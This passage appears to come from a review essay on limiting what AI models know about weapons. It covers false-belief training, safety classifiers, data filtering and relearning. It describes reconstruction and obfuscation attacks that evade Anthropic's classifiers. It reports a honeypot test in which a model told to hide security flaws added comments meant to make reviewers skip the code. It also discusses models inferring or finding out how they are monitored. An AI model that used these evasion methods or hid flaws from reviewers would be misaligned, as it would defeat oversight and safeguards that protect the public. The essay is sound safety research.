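According to Sutradhar and Roger, models trained separately on each false claim also become worse at telling real things from invented ones, although their own method avoids most of this. Højmark and Scheurer saw general performance fall, and one of their models trailed off into gibberish in 2–10% of its responses.

### Trust between developers and models

Teaching a model false information can make it harder for developers to tell when the model is deceiving them. Probes for truth might catch a model lying, but they would be less useful if training had blurred the difference between true and false. Sutradhar and Roger also tried rewarding their model for using a fact without mentioning the tag it came from, even in its written reasoning. They warn that this may have taught the model to stop mentioning the tag without strengthening its belief in the fact. A developer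 who trains a model to conceal the source of its beliefs has less reason to trust its reasoning on other subjects.

The model may also lose trust in its developers. Wang and colleagues worry that models that come to expect people to tamper with their beliefs will stop taking true statements at face value. This could matter if, for example, a company wanted to offer a misaligned model a deal in return for revealing its aims. Wang and colleagues also note that current models often express discomfort at learning false information, and that nobody knows whether models have preferences that matter morally.

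*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a speculative forum post, applies a similar worry to synthetic stories about well-behaved AIs. A capable model might recognise the stories as fabricated because nothing else in its training data refers to them. It might then take on the role of a child who rebels after discovering that its parents lied. One reader replied that developers could tell the model that the stories are synthetic. That works for stories about good conduct, which can set an example without being believed, but a model that knows which virology documents are false has little reason to rely on them.

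Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that a company using the technique in a widely deployed model tell both the model and the public, without revealing which facts are false. In an online discussion, a defender of this policy compared it to a virology professor who announces on the first day that the course contains some errors, to hinder any student planning a weapon. The defender argued that students could still trust the professor about everything else. A critic replied that fine-tuning is one of a model's most trusted sources of information, so admitting to lies there might lead the model to doubt everything. Another weakness of the analogy is that honest students wouldn't know which parts of the virology course to believe.

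The technique is easier to defend in research models that the public never uses. Researchers can use it to build models with known faults and to set honeypots, situations designed to expose a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues taught a model the false claim that human reviewers always skip code marked with a comment such as "ignore the below code", then instructed it to hide security flaws in code. The model sometimes added these comments, which could have led reviewers to the flaws, even though it recognised the claim as false when it saw the true version beside it.

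Simply stating the claim in the prompt also worked, so the synthetic documents weren't necessary here. Sutradhar and Roger got a similar result when they tried to influence whether a model thought it was being tested. Wang and colleagues expect the documents to matter more for models that don't believe their prompts. They also think a false belief about security or monitoring might not have to be firm, since making a misaligned model less certain of its situation could be enough.

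Even if developers deceive only research models in the laboratory, deployed models may still trust them less. As the critic in the online discussion pointed out, a deployed model can't always be sure it isn't a research model in a test, so it may also doubt true statements from its developers.

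## The case for a knowledgeable model behind safeguards

The methods described so far either limit what a model knows or teach it errors. The main alternative is to let the model learn dangerous subjects, and to control what reaches the user. Anthropic looked into filtering as a defence against chemical and biological weapons but chose this alternative instead. Jerry Wei, who works on the company's misuse safeguards, explained the decision in an online post in early 2026.

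Wei granted that filtering, unlike most safeguards, would still work after a jailbreak or theft of the weights. But when Anthropic removed only the text directly about chemical and biological weapons, its models' abilities in those areas fell relatively little. Removing more gave mixed results. Wei thought further research could have improved the results, but that making a model truly unhelpful with such weapons would probably require removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry. That would make the model much less useful to scientists, and Wei wasn't sure the reduction in risk would be worth it. Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools.

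A narrow filter keeps the model useful but doesn't make it much safer, while a broad one removes much of what biologists want it for. Another participant in the discussion argued that once a model can search the web, even a developer with a perfect filter needs another safeguard, such as monitoring, to stop the model from finding dangerous information and passing it on. A developer with good enough monitoring wouldn't need the filter.

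That last step assumes the monitoring is nearly perfect. Suppose one attack in 100 gets past it, and in half of those cases a filtered model can't help, even with a search engine. The filter then halves the number of successful attacks. It also offers some protection if someone steals the weights, when the company's monitoring offers none.

Wei limited the argument to chemical and biological weapons, and didn't rule out filtering out subjects with few beneficial uses or research on controlling AI systems. So the case against filtering out virology doesn't necessarily apply to information that could help a model scheme.

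### How the classifiers work

Anthropic's preferred safeguard is a set of constitutional classifiers, separate programs that check conversations for dangerous content. They are named after a written list of what to block and allow, which is separate from the constitution that describes Claude's character. Developers use the list to generate harmful and harmless examples, then train the classifiers on them. Anthropic says the classifiers aren't meant to block single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

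The first version of the safeguard, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. It raised the refusal rate for ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around it. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a dangerous question through something harmless, such as a computer program, and asks the model to put them together. In an obfuscation attack, the user has the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that a classifier that checks the answer without the prompt is likely to miss the danger.

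Both kinds of attack tend to make the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally but 32% and 49% under two such attacks. The gap between the two lower scores worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

The newer system reads each answer together with its prompt. It works in stages to save computing power:

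1. While the model writes, a probe uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether the conversation is harmful. This costs almost nothing, since the model has already calculated that activity.
2. If the probe's score is high enough, the system passes the conversation to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. About 5.5% of traffic gets this far.
3. The system combines the two scores: final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.
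4. If the final score is too high, the system blocks the answer.

A false alarm from the probe only triggers a second check, so developers can make the probe very sensitive without annoying many users. The probe and the classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so they are more accurate together than either is alone.

Anthropic tested each version by paying people to find a single attack that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

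| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (previous system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Prompt and answer read together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, without the probe | 5 in 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages, with the probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

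If the previous system added about as much to the cost of running a model as the first published version did, the newest one adds roughly

0.035 × 23.7% ≈ 0.8%

This is close to the share of training compute that O'Brien and colleagues used for filtering, though classifiers require compute every time someone uses the model.

The security result is good but less certain than it looks in the table. In about 1,700 hours of trying, nobody found an attack on the newest system that worked on all eight questions. But only one high-risk vulnerability was found, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 2.8 per 100,000 attempts, a range that includes the previous system's rate. Experts working outside the paid programme found universal attacks on the two-stage system without the probe, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Safeguards on other subjects have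 failed too. DIGIT reported in summer 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had been subject to restrictions after researchers at Amazon got past its safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities.

### What screening costs biologists

A refusal rate of 0.05% means the system blocks one request in 2,000, but most requests to Claude have nothing to do with biology. If one request in 200 came from professional biologists, and all the blocked requests were theirs, the system would block 10% of biologists' requests.

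In practice, Anthropic has blocked far more than that on its strongest models. It released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

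By August, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of rerouted biology questions by about 85%. Fable 5 could now interpret lab results and help doctors with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Such research is often hard to tell apart from weapons work. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash.

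So a model can know a lot of virology without being much help to most virologists. The classifier cost them about as much help as a broad filter would have, so Wei's argument about useful science is weaker than it first appears. The main advantage of classifiers is that mistakes are easier to correct. Anthropic restored most of the blocked answers within about two months by retraining a small program, whereas a company that has filtered out too much biology has to train the large model further. Anthropic can also relax the safeguards for particular people, and it now gives verified life scientists access to several Claude models with fewer restrictions on biology.

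### O'Brien's reply

Kyle O'Brien, a joint first author of *Deep Ignorance*, was glad that Wei had shared Anthropic's experience but thought the post left out too much to settle the question, since it gave no figures and didn't describe the filter. A simple list of banned words and a multi-stage pipeline can give very different results, so a failure with one may not count against the other.

O'Brien also asked which tests Anthropic had used. A model that scores low on a multiple-choice exam such as WMDP might still be useful to someone carrying out a long project, and expert-designed tests of such projects may produce a different result. It was also unclear whether Anthropic had run all the relevant experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

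It was also unclear whether Anthropic had replaced the text it removed. *Deep Ignorance* substituted extra documents on general biology, and O'Brien reported that this prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. Further training on safe material might also help. If Anthropic did neither, its models may have lost more useful knowledge of biology than necessary.

Other readers pointed out that several of Wei's claims were predictions, and that Chen and colleagues' experiment at Anthropic had made filtering look better. The two accounts are compatible if Anthropic was aiming for more than the reduction in that experiment. One participant wrote that the company wanted to keep its models from giving significant help to someone making a weapon, even when the models could use tools. A leading model could lose a third of its margin over random guessing, as Chen and colleagues' model did,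 and still be well above the threshold for significant help.

O'Brien then proposed a plan, similar to Rathi and Radford's, that would avoid much of the tradeoff. A filtered general assistant, with perhaps enough biology for the first year of a PhD, would serve more than 99% of users. Only registered specialists would get a copy trained further on the removed material.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is available to everyone, while Mythos is available only through programmes for trusted users and a security product. Anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards has access to all the knowledge in Mythos. Under O'Brien's design, they would reach a model that had never learned the most dangerous material. But the company would have to train and run a second model, and it couldn't adjust the boundary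 between the two as quickly as it can retrain a classifier.

The argument for classifiers also depends on the company keeping control of the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that anyone who downloads a model can easily disable its classifiers. O'Brien therefore thinks that the tradeoff is open to reasonable debate for closed models like Claude, but that developers of open-weight models still need filtering or something like it.

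### Broad subjects and narrow topics

Wei and O'Brien disagree mainly about how easily a developer can separate dangerous biology from useful biology. In their review of open-weight models, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering gives lasting protection when it removes an entire field of science or engineering, but it doesn't seem to for narrower scientific topics or simple behaviours such as rudeness. Bengio and colleagues draw a similar distinction in the *International AI Safety Report*. The evidence is still thin, because Casper and colleagues cite a single study for narrow topics, and some of their evidence for broad fields comes from their own work on *Deep Ignorance*.

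If this pattern holds, it makes filtering more harmful to science. Scientists would lose least if a developer removed only the few topics closest to weapons, but filtering works badly when it is that narrow. It works best when it removes the whole surrounding field, which scientists need.

Filtering out a narrow topic probably has limited effect because the topic has so much in common with the subjects around it. Suppose a dangerous procedure has 20 steps, of which 17 are standard laboratory techniques and three are specific to the weapon. After narrow filtering, the model can still help with the 17, leaving the attacker only three to find elsewhere. To stop the model from helping with most of the procedure, the developer would also have to remove techniques that laboratories use every day.

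O'Brien replies that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* kept their scores in school and college biology. That is good evidence that students wouldn't lose much, but it doesn't answer Wei's concern about researchers, because the study didn't test harmless biology at their level. Diamant and colleagues' expert-level test exposed large losses in unlearned models, and running it on filtered models would help settle the dispute.

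Cybersecurity skill may be even harder to separate from general ability. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic deliberately left cyber-focused training out of Claude Opus 5, but the model became better at cybersecurity as its general abilities improved. In one set of tests, it found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Claude Mythos 5. It was much worse at turning them into working attacks, succeeding on four challenges while Mythos 5 succeeded on 13.

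Finding a flaw in a program seems to come with being good at programming, while exploiting it may take more specialised skill. But this wasn't a test of filtering, because leaving out extra training on a subject doesn't remove that subject from the pretraining data. Mythos 5 may also have done better at the attacks simply because it was the stronger model.

### What developers have disclosed

Companies have published very little about what they filter. The clearest published example is gpt-oss, OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model. OpenAI reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information, so it had evidently been filtering its closed models as well. It also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025).

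Casper and colleagues describe the filtering of gpt-oss as ineffective. They don't generalize this to all filtering, because companies rarely disclose how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to do it. Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, made the same complaint to Fortune, calling the companies "incredibly secretive" and attributing this to competition and worries about copyright (Goldman, 2025, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*).

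Anthropic's disclosures are vaguer. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 says only that the training data went through "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including removing duplicates and using classifiers. A participant in the discussion of Wei's post wrote that Anthropic had also filtered out some weapons-related material, hoping to keep the model below the threshold at which the company's rules require stronger, ASL-3 safeguards. This is one person's account, but it fits what happened next. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold but couldn't rule it out, so it released the model with the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

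Anthropic now assumes that even its smaller models need such protection. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) rates models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

| Threshold | What a model above it could do | Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon | Treated as above |
| CB-2 | Stand in for the rare expertise needed to develop a new weapon | Judged to be below |

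The first rating is deliberately cautious, since Anthropic finds it difficult to be sure that any model is above CB-1. The second depends on weaknesses that experts found when testing the model. Opus 5.5 struggled to come up with new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on papers' abstracts, and made scientific errors that non-experts didn't catch. MCNAIR independently reviewed the same judgement for Mythos 5.1 and found that most of it depended on tests of this kind.

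These are mostly failures of judgement and imagination rather than gaps in the model's training data. If they keep Opus 5.5 below the higher threshold, a later model could cross it through better reasoning, without any new facts about weapons. For now, Anthropic uses classifiers to block help with known weapons and restricts Opus 5.5's answers on dual-use biology research.

### How much a model helps a beginner

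Filters and classifiers both matter more if a model's help makes a real difference to someone in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading chatbots of the time, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

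The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. They had five tasks, which together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence:

- measuring small amounts of liquid accurately
- keeping human cells alive and growing
- assembling pieces of DNA
- producing a virus, in this case one carrying a gene for a fluorescent protein
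- measuring RNA.

Nobody taught them how to do any of this. They received a goal for each task and a list of available materials, some of which were irrelevant.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The chatbots seemed most useful for growing cells, where 69% succeeded with them and 55% without, although chance could explain even that difference. People with chatbots also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks.

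The models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. People who used the chatbots more didn't do better at growing cells, and the chatbot group came to see the models as less helpful during the study.

The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the chatbot group to finish the central tasks, and far fewer did. With so few successes, the study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After combining the results from all five tasks, the researchers' best estimate was that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, and a value below 1 would mean that chatbots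 made success less likely.

The comparison also gives a rough upper limit on what filtering could have achieved. The beginners in the internet group had no help from a model, so even a perfect filter could have removed no more than the difference between the two groups, which was probably modest in mid-2025. The trial can't show how much of that difference came from the models' knowledge of biology and how much from their ability to reason and explain.

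These tasks show how hard it is to separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge. Growing cells and assembling DNA are routine in medical research. A filter that stopped a model from helping with them would have to remove a large part of ordinary molecular biology, which Wei thought was too much to lose.

The participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, which are now several generations old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, because newer models make fewer errors with genetic sequences and people are getting better at using them. However, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, while a real attacker would have to set one up and obtain the materials. The trial gives good reason to doubt that the high-scoring models of 2025 were dangerous in the hands of beginners, but only weak reason to doubt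 that Opus 5.5 would be.

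## Whether withheld knowledge comes back

Jerry Wei of Anthropic expected filtering to become less useful as models do more research with tools, since a model can look up what it never learned. A model might also work out the missing knowledge from what it already knows, or someone might retrain it. Filtering prevents some of these much more effectively than others.

### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

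In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that even perfect unlearning can't control what a language model does, because the model can use facts from its prompt that its weights lack.

"UnUnlearning" uses an example about animals to show how deleted knowledge can return. Suppose a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. A developer who doesn't want the model to reason about tigers deletes that concept completely. The model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras, so a user can describe a tiger in one sentence and the model can reason about tigers again. Similarly, a model that knows enough chemistry could reason about a bomb from a description of its properties.

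If M is the original model, M̂ is the model after unlearning and X̂ is a set of questions on the forbidden subject, their claim is

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

With the right prompt, a model that has unlearned material answers roughly as the original did. No unlearning method can do better than a model that never saw the material, and the same argument applies to that model, so it also covers filtering training data. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to screen prompts and answers, although they expect screening to miss some requests whose danger depends on context.

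This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and its strength depends on the kind of knowledge withheld. It is nearly conclusive for a fact that fits in a sentence, but weaker for the practical skill of keeping cells alive, which people find hard to write down.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use withheld knowledge when it was supplied in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from biology papers in WMDP's forget set. The questions were meant to be answerable by an expert without the abstract, but hard for a layperson without it and trivial with it. The models took the test "closed-book" and then "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well on the open-book version.

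Circuit breaking helped. This extra training aims to leave the model's internal activity unchanged on harmless text, while making its activity on dangerous text orthogonal to what it was before:

M(t) · M₀(t) ≈ 0

Here M₀(t) is the original model's representation of a token t, and M(t) is the representation after circuit breaking. The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. A total of zero means the new representation is perpendicular to the old one, so later layers can't easily read the old information from it.

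Circuit breaking depends on what a text is about, so it also affects passages in the prompt. Filtered models with this training did badly on the open-book questions even though the prompt contained the answers. A virologist who pasted in a paper and asked for help with it would presumably get poor help too.

No defence survived an attack that combined fine-tuning with the open-book test, because fine-tuning quickly disables circuit breaking and the abstract provided in the test then supplies the information that filtering removed.

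O'Brien and colleagues reply in a footnote that if a search engine can find the dangerous text, a person can use the search engine directly, so the model adds little. This argument fits their own test well, because Claude wrote the questions so that anyone with the abstract could answer them. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues also gives it some support, because beginners with only the internet did about as well as those who also had mid-2025 chatbots.

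A person could often find the same text without a model, but finding a text is often easier than using it. A model might pick out the six relevant papers from several hundred, identify two that conflict, and explain to a beginner why an experiment failed. Filtering leaves most of the reasoning needed for this in place, and nobody has measured how much more a filtered model with a good search tool would help a novice than the search tool alone. Whether a person could find the text also doesn't matter for scheming, where the model does the searching. A model that finds a description of its own monitoring in a company's files has obtained information its developers wanted to hide from it.

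### Working it out from what remains

A developer can delete every statement of a dangerous fact and still leave hints to it, for example in descriptions of ordinary laboratory procedures. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can combine scattered hints during training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about how far known cities were from a place they called "City 50337". No statement named the place, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away.

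When the researchers then asked what City 50337 was, the model could answer Paris. Across five hidden cities, it gave the right name 56% of the time. It could also often pick out the local food from a list. The distances were no longer in its prompt and it wrote down no reasoning, so it had apparently drawn the conclusion during training. Overseers who monitor a model by reading what it writes would have had no written reasoning to check. A model could in principle use the same kind of inference to learn how people test and monitor it, even if no single document explained this.

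The ability was unreliable. Models could state the definitions of simple functions, such as x + 14, after seeing only example inputs and outputs, but they struggled with more complicated ones. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. Treutlein and colleagues doubted that the models of 2024 could do this with the far more complex information that matters for safety.

Models have improved a great deal since, but the experiment has another limitation. GPT-3.5 already knew where Paris was and what people eat there, so it only had to recognise which familiar city fitted the distances. A model working out how to build a weapon would have to construct a procedure it had never seen described.

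Marosi and Antal (2026) came closer to testing this in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They trained models on chess games, Othello games, molecules written as text, strings of brackets, and web pages, and in each case withheld a particular skill. In chess, the skill was responding to check, when a player must save their king from attack.

The researchers trained some chess models only on games without checks, then showed them the first check in each of 2,000 new games. Among the legal replies, these models ranked the human player's move highest in 65–68% of the games, compared with 68–71% for models that had trained on checks. The models trained without checks had therefore learned nearly everything about how best to answer a check from other positions.

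The ranking makes this result look more impressive than it is, because it leaves out illegal moves. Another model had read games with checks but received no training on how to reply to them. It was good at choosing between escapes, but when its king was in check, it gave 48% of its probability to moves that ignored the attack, compared with 2% for a fully trained model.

The models that had never seen a check also learned part of the rule. Marosi and Antal tested them on pairs of positions with the same two candidate moves, where the move that was legal in one position was illegal in the other. A model that ignored the board would never get both right. The smallest model preferred the legal move in both positions in 65% of pairs and the largest in 78%, compared with 93–97% for fully trained models.

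The molecular models recovered almost none of the withheld knowledge. In SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text, a digit marks the point where a ring of atoms closes. A model not trained on these digits gave the correct one a probability of 0.0004. Chemistry determines where a ring closes, but marking that point with a digit is a convention that can't be learned from the rest of the data.

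Whether a model can infer a fact depends on how closely that fact follows from the rest of the data. A dangerous procedure probably contains some steps that a model could infer and others that it couldn't. General chemistry may imply that a reaction needs cooling, but a particular genetic sequence, like the SMILES digit, is harder to infer. A filter that leaves in enough science for a model to infer the first kind of step could still withhold the second.

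However, the missing convention was easy to teach. Two training steps with the digits restored raised the probability of the correct digit from 0.0004 to 0.36. A model may therefore show no sign of a skill yet need little training to acquire it.

### Retraining a model on what it missed

Marosi and Antal measured how close their models were to the withheld skill by restoring the withheld training and counting the tokens needed to reach a fixed level of skill. The best-trained chess models needed less than 1% of the tokens a new model would need, or 3–7.5% including the steps used to restart training.

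A control experiment showed that these models had not simply become fast learners. The researchers shuffled the labels of the moves to create a false rule for replying to check. A new model learned the false rule about as easily as the true one, but the chess models trained without checks needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the false rule, because general training had already taught them part of the true one.

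The results also favour filtering over unlearning. Chess models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn it as models that had learned it and then lost it. This is consistent with earlier studies, in which models quickly relearned what they had unlearned. However, filtering lost much of this advantage when it let some of the data through. Small models that had trained on 3% of the replies to check needed only a quarter as much retraining as models that had trained on none.

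Marosi and Antal found that a low test score was a poor guide to how easily a skill would return. They compared pairs of training runs that started from models with almost no sign of the skill. The model with the lower score needed more retraining in only 53% of the pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. A developer therefore can't conclude from a near-chance exam score that the knowledge would be hard to restore.

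#### Models of proteins and genomes

Retraining is a particular concern for specialised biological models, which are often small and open-weight. Maiwald and colleagues found that their filtered protein models fell further behind the unfiltered ones as model size increased. When they fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral proteins, the gap almost entirely closed at every size. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, the computing cost less than $80.

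Fine-tuning the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on permitted laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins slightly improved its predictions for viral proteins. The correlation with real measurements rose from 0.14 to 0.21, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead.

Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA, has a similar filter. Its developers left out the viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus). Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how well the filter holds. (This is Boyi Wei of Princeton, not Jerry Wei of Anthropic.)

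Researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on a group of related virus species but held one species back. Within 50 training steps, the model predicted the missing species' genome about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. It did much worse when they held back a whole genus, the next level up in biological classification. Its predictions improved partially after 1,000 steps in one family of viruses, but did not improve significantly after 2,000 steps in another.

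Wei and colleagues also found a signal in the model before any fine-tuning. They trained a linear probe on Evo 2's internal activity to predict how mutations affect viruses, and its predictions correlated with laboratory results at 0.16, comparable to the correlation for a protein model whose developers hadn't filtered out viruses. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a blog post by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, discusses this under the heading "The Dangerous Knowledge Was Never Truly Gone".

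The heading overstates the result. The unfiltered comparison model was ESM-2, which Maiwald and colleagues describe as relatively poor at predicting viral mutations, so matching it doesn't take much predictive ability. Some of the signal also came from the probe's training on viral measurements. The same kind of probe reached about 0.10 when trained on Llama, an ordinary language model with no training on genomes. Nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so the study can't show how much the filter removed. According to the blog post, Evo 2's predictions are far too weak for reliable malicious use.

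#### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, report the lowest resistance to relearning in any of these studies. They followed Rathi and Radford in using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on medical papers and counted the tokens needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers. A model with about a billion parameters needed only about 100,000 tokens, the length of a novel.

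Glarou and Jaggi tried to improve on filtering alone by also training the model against the forbidden subject, medicine. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining on the filtered text, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the deleted documents.

| Millions of tokens needed to match the unfiltered model | 113M parameters | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
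| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

Suppression raised the requirement about twentyfold for the largest model. This is surprising because suppression uses gradient ascent, which tends to ruin a model when developers use it for unlearning after pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that continued pretraining on harmless text preserves the model's other abilities while the ascent steps suppress its medical knowledge. Six other, more elaborate suppression methods gave a worse balance between resistance and general ability.

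The side effects were fairly small. At the largest size, the model with suppression had about the same general loss as an unfiltered model. It was worse at biology than the model with document filtering alone, but better than the model with token filtering.

The advantage looks smaller on medical questions, where the suppressed models were no better protected than the token-filtered models by the end of the longest attacks. Glarou and Jaggi also pretrained only one model of each kind, and they acknowledge that 2.09 million tokens is still a small number. It amounts to a few thousand research abstracts.

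### Why the retraining results differ so much

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, 3,000 times as many as Glarou and Jaggi needed to undo document filtering. Both results can be right because the studies measured very different things.

| Study and largest model | What counted as recovery | Tokens of retraining | Share of pretraining tokens |
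|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | Matching the unfiltered model on virology questions | 305 million, without full recovery | 0.055% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion, document filtering | Matching the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion, with suppression | The same | 2.09 million | 0.010% |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion | Matching the unfiltered model's loss on viral proteins | Up to 1.4 billion | Up to 0.4% |

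The choice of measure probably matters most. Loss on medical papers reflects how well a model predicts every word, including the stock phrases and section headings that all such papers share. A filtered model can learn these quickly through fine-tuning without learning much medicine. The unfiltered model it had to match was trained on educational web pages and wasn't fine-tuned on medical papers, so it lacked this advantage. Learning the style of medical papers doesn't help a model answer an exam question about a particular virus.

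The unfiltered models used for comparison also had very different amounts of pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi's billion-parameter model was pretrained on about 20 billion tokens, and O'Brien and colleagues' model on 550 billion. A filtered model catches up sooner with an unfiltered model that has learned less. As a share of pretraining, the difference between the two studies shrinks from 3,000-fold to about 110-fold.

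The filtered subject also makes a difference, as it did in the comparison with Rathi and Radford's results. Medicine is much broader than the virology in WMDP, so a medical filter probably still leaves more related text in the training data than a virology filter does.

Marosi and Antal filtered Rust, a programming language, out of the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model until 3% of the Rust remained. When they resumed training on unfiltered text, the share of the model's Rust programs that would compile rose from 18% to 37%, close to the 41% for a model trained without the filter. The resumed training used 13% as many tokens as the original training. They contrast this with the 0.055% in O'Brien and colleagues' attack, which makes the attack look far too short to be a serious test, but the comparison needs some care.

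But Rust made up only about 0.22% of the unfiltered text. The amount of Rust that the model read while recovering was therefore roughly

13% × 0.22% ≈ 0.03%

of its original training text. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned only on relevant papers, so by this measure their attack was the larger of the two. Their models' resistance is a real result, at least for recall of facts.

The protein models needed more tokens than O'Brien and colleagues used, but the bill came to less than $80 because the models were small. Maiwald and colleagues price one of O'Brien's fine-tuning runs at about $50, and on that basis estimate that reversing the virology filter would cost under $100, although the filtered models hadn't fully caught up by the end of those runs. In all of these studies, an attacker who already had the right data could afford the computing power.

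### How a wider gap can take less data to close

Filtered models fall further behind unfiltered ones as both get larger, the pattern behind Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold slowdown. In the same experiments, though, larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining computation to recover, which seems odd given their bigger deficit.

The amount of retraining depends on the size of the gap and on how fast the model learns. Suppose a small filtered model is 10 points behind on a medical exam and gains one point per million tokens of medical text, so it needs 10 million tokens to catch up. A larger one might be 20 points behind but need only two million tokens, because it has already learned the surrounding science and gains 10 points per million.

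Marosi and Antal put this into a formula. Let f be the share of a skill's examples that a model trains on, and let τ be how much the rest of the data teaches about the skill, relative to the skill's own examples. The odds that the model responds correctly, compared with those of a fully trained model with the same general ability, are then

odds of filtered model / odds of fully trained model = (f + τ) / (1 + τ)

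With a perfect filter, f is 0. Early in the training of the chess models, τ was about 0.15, so the odds for a model with no training on checks were 0.15 / 1.15 ≈ 13% of the fully trained model's. Later, τ fell to about 0.014 and that share fell to 1.4%. The gap widened because the fully trained model gained more and more from the examples that the filtered model lacked, not because the filtered model forgot anything.

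The same progress reduced the number of tokens needed to learn the skill. Marosi and Antal measured how far a fully trained model with the same general ability exceeded the target skill level. Each time that model's odds of a correct response grew by a further factor of 2.7, the filtered model needed only about a tenth as many tokens to reach the target in chess and on web text, and a quarter as many for molecules. A fully trained model's lead therefore indicates both how far behind the filtered model is and how quickly it can learn the skill.

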